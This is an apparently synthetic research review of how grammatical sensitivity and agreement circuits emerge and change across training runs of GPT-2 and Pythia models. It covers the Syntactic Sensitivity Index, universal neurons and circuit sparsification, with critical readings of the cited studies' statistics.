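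*Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes removing one type of neuron at different points in training from a small spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. None of 13 runs failed to learn when these neurons were missing from the start, but 2 of 13 failed when they were removed at epoch 5, and 1 of 12 at epochs 10 and 25. None of 12 failed at epoch 50. One run reached 99.5 per cent accuracy when the neurons were missing from the start, but only 53 per cent when they were removed at epoch 5. The paper's explanation is that the other neurons had come to rely on them. The numbers are too small to establish the pattern. If failure were equally likely whether the neurons were missing from the start or removed at epoch 5, both failures would fall in the epoch-5 group about a quarter of the time.

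For Wasserstein neurons, researchers could retrain a small Pythia model from the same initial weights and data, clamping the neurons that had high WD at the end of the original run. If they clamped them from step 0, other neurons might take on their role and the model might learn grammar normally. Starting the clamping at step 5,000 or 50,000 instead, and continuing to train, would show how easily the model could replace them at each stage. To test whether the model needs negative differentiation at all, they would have to clamp every neuron, which amounts to training with an activation function that outputs zero for all negative values. Meta's OPT, a ReLU model, shows that a network trained this way can still develop Wasserstein neurons, even though Llama needs its negative outputs once it has learned to use them.

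## Does syntactic sensitivity emerge at the same time and place in every training run?

Language models that differ only in their random seed become sensitive to grammar in much the same layers and learn grammatical phenomena in a similar order. It is less clear whether they develop the same kinds of neurons, because neurons are hard to match between runs. *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares several runs layer by layer. It also reports a "critical period" that ends after about 16 million tokens, but the paper's own statistical test is evidence against this.

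### The Syntactic Sensitivity Index

Duan and colleagues feed a model both sentences of each BLiMP minimal pair. In every layer, they average the vectors of a sentence's tokens and scale the result to length 1. They then subtract the ungrammatical sentence's vector from the grammatical one's:

Δh = h_g − h_u

The Syntactic Sensitivity Index (SSI) measures whether these difference vectors point the same way for all pairs that test the same phenomenon. For a phenomenon p in a given layer,

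SSI = (average cosine between two pairs from p) − (average cosine between a pair from p and a pair from another phenomenon)

Suppose two agreement pairs give the difference vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), and an ellipsis pair gives (4, −3). The cosine between the two agreement vectors is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosines between the ellipsis vector and the agreement vectors are 0 and 0.28, which average 0.14. The SSI for agreement is therefore 0.96 − 0.14 = 0.82.

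If the ellipsis pair gives (1, 1) instead, its cosine with both agreement vectors is 0.99, so the SSI falls to −0.03. The layer separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences just as consistently as before, but now in the same direction for both phenomena. A low SSI can therefore mean that a layer has a general signal for grammatical errors.

A layer can also represent a verb's number perfectly and still have a low SSI for agreement. With a singular subject, the difference vector runs from *laugh* to *laughs*, and with a plural subject it runs from *laughs* to *laugh*. In a set with equal numbers of each, the cosines between these vectors are about 1 or −1 and nearly cancel out. To get a high SSI on such a set, the layer has to represent the mismatch between subject and verb. Conversely, pairs that always swap the same few words may have similar difference vectors for that reason alone.

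Real values are much smaller than those in these examples. SSI rose by an average of only 0.02 between the untrained model and the last checkpoint, although the rise was highly significant (t = 12.94).

### Which neurons count as sensitive?

To find individual neurons, Duan and colleagues apply two criteria to each neuron's entry in Δh. The neuron's average correlation across the pairs of a phenomenon must be in the top 25 per cent and more than two standard deviations above a background distribution from other phenomena (z > 2). It is unclear from the description how they compute the correlation, since each pair gives only one number per neuron and a correlation needs two series of numbers.

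The definition of a neuron is also ambiguous. Duan and colleagues describe it both as an activation in the MLP block and as a dimension of the model's hidden representation, which are different things in a transformer. They give a total of 9,216 neurons for GPT-2 small, which matches 12 layers with 768 entries in each output vector. The model has 36,864 MLP neurons, 3,072 per layer. For Pythia 2.8B they give a total of 817,920, but the 2,890 neurons they selected are the stated 3.53 per cent only if the total is 81,920, or 32 layers of 2,560 entries. Their "neurons" are therefore almost certainly entries in each layer's output vector, like the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied, and not MLP neurons.

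In the original GPT-2, zeroing the selected 5 per cent of entries raised perplexity on grammatical sentences by an average of 631 points, while zeroing as many random entries had a negligible effect. In Pythia 2.8B, zeroing the selected entries raised perplexity by 16,414 points more than zeroing random ones.

Duan and colleagues conclude that the model needs these entries for accurate syntactic predictions, but perplexity can't establish that. If perplexity rose from 100 to 731 on a grammatical sentence and from 120 to 900 on its ungrammatical partner, the model would still prefer the grammatical one. An increase of this size also means the model can barely predict text properly. A perplexity-matched control like Kong and colleagues', scored on BLiMP, would help test Duan and colleagues' conclusion.

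### SSI and accuracy during training

Duan and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 small models, with 124 million parameters. Two runs, with seeds 1 and 7, used 7 GB of text, and another run with seed 7 used 13 GB of Wikipedia. They analysed a fourth run, with seed 123, only at the end of training. They mention five models but describe only these four. They saved checkpoints at each doubling from 1 million to 2,048 million tokens, and used Pythia-160M checkpoints over the same range. In Pythia, 2,048 million tokens is about step 1,000, so the comparison covers less than 1 per cent of that model's training and falls entirely within the learning-rate warm-up.

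For each checkpoint, they calculated how far SSI and BLiMP accuracy were from their values at the last checkpoint:

ΔSSI = |SSI_final − SSI_checkpoint|

ΔAcc = |Acc_final − Acc_checkpoint|

They standardised both and fitted a regression that allows for differences between layers, phenomena and seeds. The coefficient was 0.15 for GPT-2 (t = 9.50) and 0.14 for Pythia (t = 6.37). In GPT-2, a checkpoint whose SSI was one standard deviation closer to its final value was about 0.15 standard deviations closer to its final accuracy.

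The link is statistically clear but weak. In a simple regression, a standardised coefficient of 0.15 would explain about 2 per cent of the variation. The t-values may also be too high, because accuracy is measured for the whole model and each figure is repeated for every layer, so the data contain fewer independent observations than rows. The result also has the shared-trend problem, since both quantities approach their final values during training.

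Duan and colleagues argue that SSI is more sensitive than trained classifiers, whose scores did not improve between the untrained model and 2,048 million tokens. The scores may instead have failed to improve because the classifiers could already use information about individual words, which also passes through an untrained network. In Pythia, the comparison may also stop before most of the improvement, since Van der Wal and colleagues' probe scores rose mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

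### The same layers and a similar order

Duan and colleagues averaged SSI over all phenomena at each layer to get a profile for each model. Profiles from different GPT-2 seeds had an average correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The layers in which sensitivity develops therefore seem to depend little on the seed. The lower correlation between the two model families can't be attributed to architecture alone, because they were also trained on different text.

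The average hides differences between phenomena. Sensitivity to ellipsis appeared first and was strongest in the lower layers. Sensitivity to argument structure (which phrases a verb can combine with) rose steeply early on in the middle layers. Sensitivity to determiner-noun agreement (*this book* rather than *these book*) came later and peaked in the upper layers. Comparing seeds separately for each phenomenon would be a stricter test than correlating the averages, because two runs could have the same average profile even if two phenomena swapped positions between them.

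SSI also increased with model size in Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and larger models had sharper peaks in the middle and upper layers. The GPT-2 model trained on more text (13 GB) had a higher SSI for determiner-noun agreement but a lower one for irregular word forms. That comparison uses one run per corpus, and the corpora differ in content as well as size.

Behavioural tests on many more seeds also point to a shared order. *Language acquisition* (2023) describes GPT-2 variants trained from 48 seeds on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested every 100 steps on 96 linguistic tasks. All the models ended above chance on 64 of the tasks. The order in which they learned these tasks was similar but far from identical, with a correlation of 0.743 between models.

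Training runs could develop in the same order but at different times. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which follows attention heads rather than neurons, reports that the boundaries between developmental stages differ slightly between seeds. The large-scale structure was much the same across seeds, and the curves for different text patterns diverged mostly after the heads began to treat those patterns differently.

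### Is there a critical period?

The evidence for a critical period is the difference in SSI between GPT-2 seeds 1 and 7. Duan and colleagues write that this difference is large between 2 and 16 million tokens and then shrinks as the two models converge. But in their statistical test, the normalised difference averages −0.02 in the early phase and 0.19 in the late one (t = 8.77), which would mean the seeds differ more after 16 million tokens. Normalising could explain the negative early average, but not why the difference increases when the models are supposed to be converging.

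Even if the convergence is real, it comes early, after 16 million of the run's 2,048 million tokens, or 0.8 per cent. Duan and colleagues describe SSI as flat at first, rising sharply in the middle of training and then levelling off, with accuracy improving alongside it. Most of the grammatical learning would therefore come after the supposed critical period.

Results from other models suggest the same. In PolyPythias, average agreement accuracy starts to rise after 540 million to 1.1 billion tokens, which is 34 to 67 times as much text. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* cites several studies suggesting that models can learn English syntax from around 100 million tokens, which is still six times as much.

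Duan and colleagues' models had made surprisingly few weight updates by 16 million tokens. Each update used 1,280 sequences. If each sequence had 1,024 tokens, the usual length for GPT-2, the models would have made only about 12 updates. With 128-token sequences, they would have made about 98. In comparison, Muckatira and colleagues' small models took 100 to 300 updates to do well on the easiest BLiMP sets.

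Convergence this early could reflect something simpler than syntax, such as the models learning which words are frequent. It could also come from the normalisation. Suppose the two seeds have SSIs of 0.001 and 0.003 at an early checkpoint, and 0.020 and 0.022 at a later one. The difference is 0.002 both times, but it falls from 100 per cent of the average to about 10 per cent. If the published measure works similarly, the seeds could appear to converge just because SSI has risen.

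The term "critical period" also normally implies that a learner who misses certain experience during the period can't fully make up for it later, which agreement between seeds doesn't show. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tests this in image-recognition networks by giving them blurred images for part of training. Blurring affected the networks' final accuracy most during the early phase of rapid learning, at around 30 epochs (passes through the data), and had little or no effect when introduced later. Turning the images upside down produced no such period.

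*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in networks with no activation function, so they don't require biological ageing. Their strength in these networks depends on the number of layers and the structure of the data. Language models could therefore, in principle, have a critical period for grammar.

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) found no critical period for learning a second language. The researchers trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens per language and six passes through each. Some models saw both languages from the start, while others began English only after finishing the first language. The late starters ended up slightly better at English than the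 models that had learned both languages together, whereas a critical period should have left them worse.

Extending the first stage to 48 passes did not change this conclusion. The model did clearly worse at English learned late only when Constantinescu and colleagues penalised changes to weights that mattered for the first language, which artificially reduced its ability to learn.

These models could have carried over grammatical knowledge from their first language. But Constantinescu and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model on the programming language Java before English, with six passes over 100 million tokens of each. It scored higher on BLiMP than most of the models that started with a natural language. It had processed about 600 million tokens before it began English, far more than 16 million, so models can't be limited to learning English grammar early in training. Code has a grammar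 of its own, though, and the researchers restarted the optimiser for the second language, which may have made late learning easier.

A direct test would be to shuffle the words within each sentence for the first 16 million tokens, train on ordinary text afterwards, and compare the final BLiMP score with that of models given the same disruption later. All the models would need to train on the same amount of ordinary text. Chen and colleagues' experiment with BERT comes closest. They found that the harm from suppressing grammatical attention depended on when the suppression ended, but they changed the model's attention rather than its training text.

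### Do different runs develop the same neurons?

Duan and colleagues also compared the individual dimensions most sensitive to syntax in seeds 1 and 7. On average, only 1.49 per cent were the same in both. They conclude that the models reach similar grammatical ability through different internal circuits.

The overlap of 1.49 per cent isn't evidence that the dimensions do different things, because dimensions, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily, and their numbers match between seeds only by chance. Two random selections of 467 out of 9,216 dimensions would share about 24, which is 5 per cent of each list or 2.6 per cent of the two lists combined.

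In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by matching neurons according to their responses. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and correlated the activation of every MLP neuron in one model with that of every MLP neuron in the others. For each neuron, they took its best match in each of the other four models and averaged the four correlations.

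Among thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline by replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer and finding the best match again. They call a neuron universal if its average best correlation with real neurons exceeds the baseline by more than 0.5. A neuron with an average of 0.80 would qualify if its baseline were 0.20, but not if it were 0.40.

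By this criterion, 4.16 per cent of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small, 1.23 per cent in GPT-2 medium and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M. Some of these respond to plurals, negation or particular verb forms, so some grammatical neurons recur from run to run. The grammatical neurons were spread throughout the network, whereas the most common universal neurons, which respond to a single word or part of a word, were mostly in the first two layers. Neurons in general tended to have their best match at a similar depth in the other models, which agrees with Duan and colleagues' result for layers.

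The remaining neurons may still represent similar information in each run. One model might use a single neuron for plural nouns while another spreads the same signal over five, none of which correlates strongly with the first model's neuron. A low share of universal neurons therefore can't show that the models process grammar differently.

Universal neurons and Wasserstein neurons both have irregular pre-activation distributions, while those of other neurons are close to Gaussian. But the pre-activations of universal neurons are usually negative and occasionally very positive, whereas those of neuron 5176, the Wasserstein neuron in Pythia 1.4B, have a long negative tail. Researchers could find out how much the two groups overlap by measuring universality and Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian for the same neurons in several PolyPythias runs.

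### When do universal neurons appear, and do they last?

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) traced universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models at checkpoints 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through training. They tried three thresholds for the excess correlation.

| Checkpoint | Universal at threshold 0.4 | Universal at threshold 0.5 | Universal at threshold 0.6 |
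|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| Step 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Step 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At each threshold, the share at the first checkpoint was already more than 80 per cent of the share at the last. Nandan and colleagues describe this as early emergence, but the first checkpoint was at step 100,000, a quarter of the way through training, so the neurons could have appeared in the first thousand steps or just before that checkpoint. The early checkpoints of PolyPythias would be better for finding out when they appeared.

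More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints. The share was above 90 per cent in layers 10 and 11 and lower in the middle of the network. Random membership would give a share of only about 5 or 6 per cent, so these neurons are very stable as a group.

The set of universal neurons may still have changed considerably. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so about 1,750 were universal at step 100,000 and 2,050 at step 200,000. If 80 per cent of the first group remained universal, they would make up about 1,400 of the second group, and nearly a third of that group would be new.

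Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means about 95 per cent of MLP neurons barely affect the predictions, which is hard to believe. A comparison with random groups of the same size from the same layers would be more convincing.

A neuron could also stay universal while its function changes, because the criterion compares it with neurons in other models at the same checkpoint, not with itself at earlier checkpoints. Wilam compared groups within a single run and found that the neurons responding most to each Python element were still changing at the last checkpoint. Those groups contain the top 5 per cent of neurons for each element, whether or not they have counterparts in other runs, so they may include many less stable neurons. Correlating each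 universal neuron's activations at step 100,000 with those at step 300,000 would show whether it still responded to the same inputs.

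## Do the neurons behind subject-verb agreement stay the same once it is learned?

In most Pythia runs, the neurons that matter most for subject-verb agreement keep that role once the model has learned it, but the model comes to depend on far fewer of them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it takes about 555 neurons to account for half of the preference for the correct verb at step 2,000, and about 31 at the end of training. The attention heads that carry the signal from the subject to the verb often change too, although accuracy hardly does. (An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention block, each of which copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.)

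These results come from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a study of Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M runs with different seeds. A circuit is a set of neurons and attention heads that together produce a behaviour.

### The task and its strict score

The models have to continue sentence openings like *The guard near the doctors*, where the right verb is singular although the nearest noun is plural. Each opening has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject, here *The guards near the doctors*. The openings combine 16 nouns for people with six prepositions, and the verbs are *is*, *was* and *has* and their plurals. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find the relevant neurons and a separate 192 to test them.

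A pair counts as correct only if the model prefers the right verb after both sentences, which is stricter than scoring each sentence separately.

| Strategy | Sentences correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the singular verb | 50% | 0% |
| Match the verb to the nearest noun | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each sentence | 50% | 25% |

The nearest noun is the same in both sentences of a pair, so any model that ignores the subject gives the same answer twice and gets exactly one wrong. The score can therefore start near zero, well below chance.

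At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, and each got less than 2 per cent of pairs right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten Pythia-410M runs was 96.9 per cent, with a range from 88.5 to 100. By the end of training, the median had fallen to 91.7 per cent. Pythia-1B fell from 99.0 per cent (190 correct pairs) at step 2,000 to 94.8 per cent (182) at the end. Its errors at the end involve a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. Yao and colleagues call the slight decline "somewhat mysterious".

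### Measuring what a group of neurons does

To measure the effect of neurons on agreement, the researchers need a quantity that changes more smoothly than accuracy. They use the agreement gap. Let b be one sentence of a pair and s its partner, with v_b and v_s as the correct verbs. Then

G_b = average of log( p(v_b | b) / p(v_s | b) )

G_s = average of log( p(v_b | s) / p(v_s | s) )

If the model handles agreement well, G_b is positive and G_s is negative. The gap can show that the model is sensitive to the subject even when accuracy does not. Suppose the log-ratio of *is* to *are* is +3 after a singular subject and +1 after a plural one. The model always chooses *is*, so its pair accuracy is zero. But with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, G_b is the average of +3 and −1, or +1.

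The researchers then test a group of neurons or heads with two interventions. To test whether the group is necessary for agreement, they replace its activations with their averages over many sentences, which removes the information about the subject's number. To test whether it is sufficient, they run the model on sentence b but give the group the activations it has for sentence s.

Necessity = (G_b − G_average) / G_b

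Sufficiency = (G_b − G_swapped) / (G_b − G_s)

In the final Pythia-1B, G_b is 3.48, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Yao and colleagues tested a circuit of 18 neurons and one head in this model. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages cut G_b to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping in the activations from the partner sentence changed G_b to −2.29, making the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the correct one. A complete switch would have given −3.48, so sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83 per cent.

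Both measures are unreliable when the model has barely learned the task. If G_b is 0.1, a random fluctuation of 0.05 in the ablated gap shifts necessity by 50 percentage points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also found necessity hard to interpret on several tasks in checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, because accuracy stayed near chance for most of training. For this reason, Yao and colleagues leave out the earliest checkpoints when they rank attention heads, so the comparison can't show which components mattered before agreement emerged.

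### From ranking to intervention

Pythia-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, too many to test in every combination. Yao and colleagues therefore rank them with an attribution method called relevance patching, or RelP, and intervene only on the highest-ranked ones. The ranking takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record each neuron's activation at the subject.
2. Calculate the gradient of the agreement gap with respect to that activation, which is how much the gap would change per unit of activation.
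3. Multiply the activation by the gradient, and average the result over the 400 pairs.

A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.15, an estimate of how much the neuron adds to the gap.

An ordinary gradient can be misleading because it describes only very small changes, and the network may respond nonlinearly to larger ones. RelP calculates the gradient on a simplified copy of the network that responds linearly. For each sentence, the copy holds fixed the attention weights and the factor that multiplies the pre-activation in GELU. The later interventions use the original model, so a poor approximation can distort the ranking but not the measured effect.

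Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed this way of ranking neurons. When they set all but about 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to their averages, the model's preference for the correct verb was nearly unchanged. They got circuits about 100 times as large when they selected entries of the MLP block's output instead of neurons. They attribute this to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so favours aligning useful signals with single neurons, but not with single entries of the output.

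From the ranking, Yao and colleagues calculate k50. They take the top k neurons at the subject position and find the smallest k for which the group is at least 50 per cent necessary and at least 50 per cent sufficient. To save time they test only powers of two and interpolate. If the lower of the two scores is 44 per cent for 16 neurons and 60 per cent for 32, then

log₂ k50 = 4 + (50 − 44) / (60 − 44) = 4.375

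which makes k50 about 21. The exact number could be anywhere from 17 to 32, so small differences in k50 mean little.

### From hundreds of neurons to a few dozen

| Run | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
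| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

The columns are training steps. Seeds 1, 6, 7 and 8 resemble seed 0 and end with 6 to 14 neurons. In most runs the steepest fall comes right after the model learns agreement, in the same early period when the weights of Wasserstein neurons change fastest. Seed 5 takes much longer.

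The decline is not always steady. Seeds 2 and 9 reach their lowest values at steps 50,000 and 18,000 and then at least double, although they still end with far fewer neurons than at step 2,000. Pythia-1B also seems to rise from 21 to 31 neurons, but both values are interpolated between 16 and 32, so the true numbers may be the same.

Part of the fall in k50 could come from the ranking. If RelP ranked neurons less accurately at step 2,000, more irrelevant neurons would appear near the top of the list and k50 would be too high. Yao and colleagues found that RelP and another attribution method, integrated gradients, agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons at the final checkpoint, but they don't report this comparison for earlier checkpoints. They did test a variant of RelP at both ends of training. At step 2,000, under both versions, the 16 highest-ranked neurons contributed a small part of what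 a pool of 1,024 neurons contributed. At the end of training, they contributed more than half.

The scores of individual neurons also suggest that the signal really became more concentrated. At the subject position in Pythia-1B, the largest single-neuron score rose from 0.05 at step 2,000 to 0.40 at the end of training, while the whole agreement gap grew only from 3.21 to 3.48.

A neuron that drops out of the k50 set hasn't necessarily lost its function. Suppose that the agreement gap is 3.0 and that the neurons' contributions simply add up:

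| | 10 strong neurons | 250 weak neurons | Neurons needed for half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 each | 0.01 each | 110 |
| Late | 0.20 each | 0.004 each | 8 |

Here k50 falls from 110 to 8, although every neuron still contributes and the strongest neurons were already the strongest before the fall. The fall in Pythia could likewise come from a few neurons growing in influence, without most of the others dropping out. Tracking the effect of the neurons that leave the set would show whether they stop contributing or are only outweighed.

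The choice of a 50 per cent threshold also affects the result. At 30 and 70 per cent, the number of neurons still generally falls, but at 70 per cent it rises again in Pythia-1B at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues attribute this rise to the model's growing use of neurons at the position where it predicts the verb, which k50 leaves out.

### Do the same neurons remain?

Most neurons in the smaller sets also appear in the larger ones. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000 were also in its set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set of 31. In the median Pythia-410M run, 85 per cent of the neurons in the smallest set belonged to the set at every checkpoint examined after step 8,000.

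Membership of the set changed more just after the models had learned agreement. In the eight ordinary Pythia-410M runs, only 43 to 73 per cent of the neurons in the set at step 5,000 had been in the much larger set at step 2,000. Random sets of these sizes would share fewer than two neurons, so the overlap was still far above chance. Between steps 8,000 and 18,000, the figure was at least 97 per cent in six of the eight runs. Accuracy stabilised by about step 2,000, membership several thousand steps later, and the number of neurons later still, around halfway through training.

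When a set grows again, it usually keeps its old members. Seed 2's set grew from 23 neurons at step 50,000 to 48 at the end, and all 23 were still there. The signal thus spread to more neurons rather than moving to different ones.

Wilam points out that the study's checkpoints are far apart and that the study doesn't estimate measurement noise. Even at a single checkpoint, ranking the neurons on different sentences would produce somewhat different sets. Ranking them separately on each half of the 400 pairs would show how much turnover to expect when the model hasn't changed. Noise would make the sets look less stable than they are, so it can't explain the high overlap, but it may explain part of the turnover between steps 2,000 and 5,000.

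### Two runs that replaced their neurons

Van der Wal and colleagues observed sudden jumps in the loss in two runs, seeds 3 and 4. In both, k50 rebounded sharply when the loss jumped, at about step 83,000 for seed 3 and 123,000 for seed 4.

The neurons changed almost completely. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's set at step 50,000 were among its final 30, and only one of seed 4's 35 was among its final 255. Seed 3 kept its ability to handle agreement throughout, and its k50 fell again after the disruption. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it, but training ended before its circuit could shrink again.

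Seed 3 is the clearest evidence that stable accuracy does not guarantee stable neurons. Different neurons became responsible for agreement, but the agreement score alone would not have revealed the change. The loss jump may not be the original cause of this replacement, because Van der Wal and colleagues found that the weight statistics of these two runs began to diverge from those of the other eight long before their benchmark scores fell.

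### A new route from subject to verb

An attention head has to carry information about number from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues measured the necessity and sufficiency of every head at that position. The table gives the lower of the two scores for the three main heads in Pythia-1B. "L15 H7" means head 7 in layer 15, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

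| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 48% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

L13 H7 had almost no effect when the model learned agreement, but it had become the most important head by step 18,000.

To find out whether the neurons changed route as well, the researchers swapped a neuron's activation for the one it has on the partner sentence and measured the effect on the verb. They then did this again while holding one head's input from that position fixed. The part of the effect that disappears must have passed through that head:

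effect through the head = Suff(neuron) − Suff(neuron, with the head's input held fixed)

For example, if swapping the neuron has a sufficiency of 6 per cent, but only 2 per cent when the head's input is held fixed, then 4 of the 6 percentage points pass through the head. Early in training, the top-ranked neurons mostly acted through L15 H7. Later, many acted through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most acted through L13 H7.

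This can happen without any change to the neuron's weights. The neuron adds its output to the running vector that all later layers receive, so a new head can pick up the same signal. L13 H7 may also have an advantage because two more layers can process its output, whereas L15 is the last layer.

The Pythia-410M runs only weakly support this idea. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head changed in six of the ten runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of those six, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. No run kept the same three leading heads.

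The circuit can shrink without changing its leading head. Seeds 0, 1, 5 and 7 kept the same leading head, and their k50 still fell to between 6 and 29. Among the eight ordinary runs, seeds 2 and 9 had the weakest leading heads at the end and also the largest final k50. The signal may be more spread out in these two runs by both measures, but two cases are too few to establish a link.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

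For the finished Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues put together the 18-neuron circuit from the worked example above.

| Component | Position and layers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons | subject, layers 1 to 12 | respond strongly to plural nouns |
| Head L13 H7 | verb prediction, layer 13 | carries the number signal from the subject |
| 3 neurons | verb prediction, layer 14 | favour the correct verb form |
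| 5 neurons | verb prediction, layers 14 and 15 | favour the wrong verb form |

The ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. One of them, neuron 5060 in layer 9, has an average output of 3.55 for plural nouns, −0.11 for singular nouns and −0.09 for words that aren't nouns. Its output is nearly the same for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns, so the singular seems to be the default at this stage.

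The ten plural detectors distinguish their inputs with large positive values, unlike neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B, but they could still have a high Wasserstein distance. Calculating this distance at each checkpoint would show whether they are Wasserstein neurons too, and whether their distributions became irregular before the model learned agreement.

A low necessity score can be misleading. The five neurons that work against agreement respond to the subject's number as reliably as the others, but setting all five to their averages increases the agreement gap by about 25 per cent, so together they have a negative necessity.

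Much of the circuit's effect passes through the head, which on its own is 67 per cent necessary and 68 per cent sufficient. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for all of this effect. Adding the neurons raises the scores to 78 and 83 per cent. This increase understates the neurons' importance, because the ten neurons at the subject act largely through the head.

The researchers built the circuit partly by hand. They started with 21 candidate neurons from RelP and another method, then removed the three that mattered least, leaving 18. They also left out the first MLP block, because ablating it at the subject badly damaged the model's predictions. They suggest that this block may create the number signal that the rest of the circuit carries. Different choices might give a smaller or more effective circuit, so 18 isn't a precise count of the neurons that agreement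 requires.

The circuit also works on sentences other than those used to find it. In 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, such as *The origins of Imagism are*, it was 73 per cent necessary and 82 per cent sufficient. It also worked for relative clauses, new subject nouns and 36 new verbs. But inserting an adverb before the verb, as in *The guard near the doctors often*, halved its sufficiency to 42 per cent. The neurons at the prediction position may work only directly after a noun, in which case other neurons would be needed after an adverb.

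### Stable algorithm, changing parts

In an earlier study of Pythia, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that components change while behaviour stays the same. They traced circuits for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Attention heads often lost their function during training, and other heads took it over.

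They concluded that the algorithm itself remains stable, but they tested this on only one task, in which the model reads *When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to* and has to continue with *Mary*. The attention heads in the circuit for this task work in three stages. One group detects the repeated name, another passes this information on, and the last copies the other name to the output. The importance of each stage stayed roughly constant after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed.

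In outline, Pythia-1B's agreement circuit also stays the same, with neurons at the subject signalling its number and a late head carrying that signal to the verb. At step 2,000, however, the main heads took the information almost entirely from the subject itself. By the end, L13 H7 also took a substantial part from the preposition, so some of the information now passed through the preposition on its way to the verb. Whether this counts as a new algorithm or a variation on the old one depends on how detailed a description one uses.

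Tigges and colleagues did not find that circuits shrink. The number of components stayed level in some cases and fluctuated in others, with no clear pattern. Their method couldn't have detected the change that Yao and colleagues report, because it treats a whole MLP block as one component. If the number of important neurons in a block fell from 100 to 2, the block would still count as one component. This limitation matters especially for agreement, which Tigges and colleagues describe as depending mainly on MLP blocks.

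Both studies use Pythia, whose training text has the same composition from start to finish. A change in the text could disturb a circuit that had seemed settled. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that in OLMo 2 1B, the circuit for the task with the two names was 50 to 70 per cent necessary from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, but only 9 to 13 per cent necessary after a final stage with a different mix of text. The model's accuracy on this task also changed considerably, so this isn't a case of a circuit changing while behaviour stayed stable.

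### Why does the circuit shrink?

Yao and colleagues hypothesise, but have not tested, that the early circuit forms partly by chance, from whatever features happen to help with agreement, and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one.

They also see a parallel with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking in small networks that had to compute the parity of a few bits in a longer string. At first, a dense group of neurons controlled the output. The network began to generalise when a small group took over. The weights of the neurons in this small group had grown quickly, while those of the other neurons slowly shrank.

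The parallel with grokking is incomplete. Merrill and colleagues describe the two groups as largely distinct, but in Pythia most of the later neurons already belonged to the earlier set. In grokking, the sparse circuit brings a large improvement on new examples, whereas Pythia's agreement accuracy was already high at step 2,000 and then fell slightly. The early circuit might still generalise less well to other sentence types, but Yao and colleagues tested only the final circuit's generalisation.

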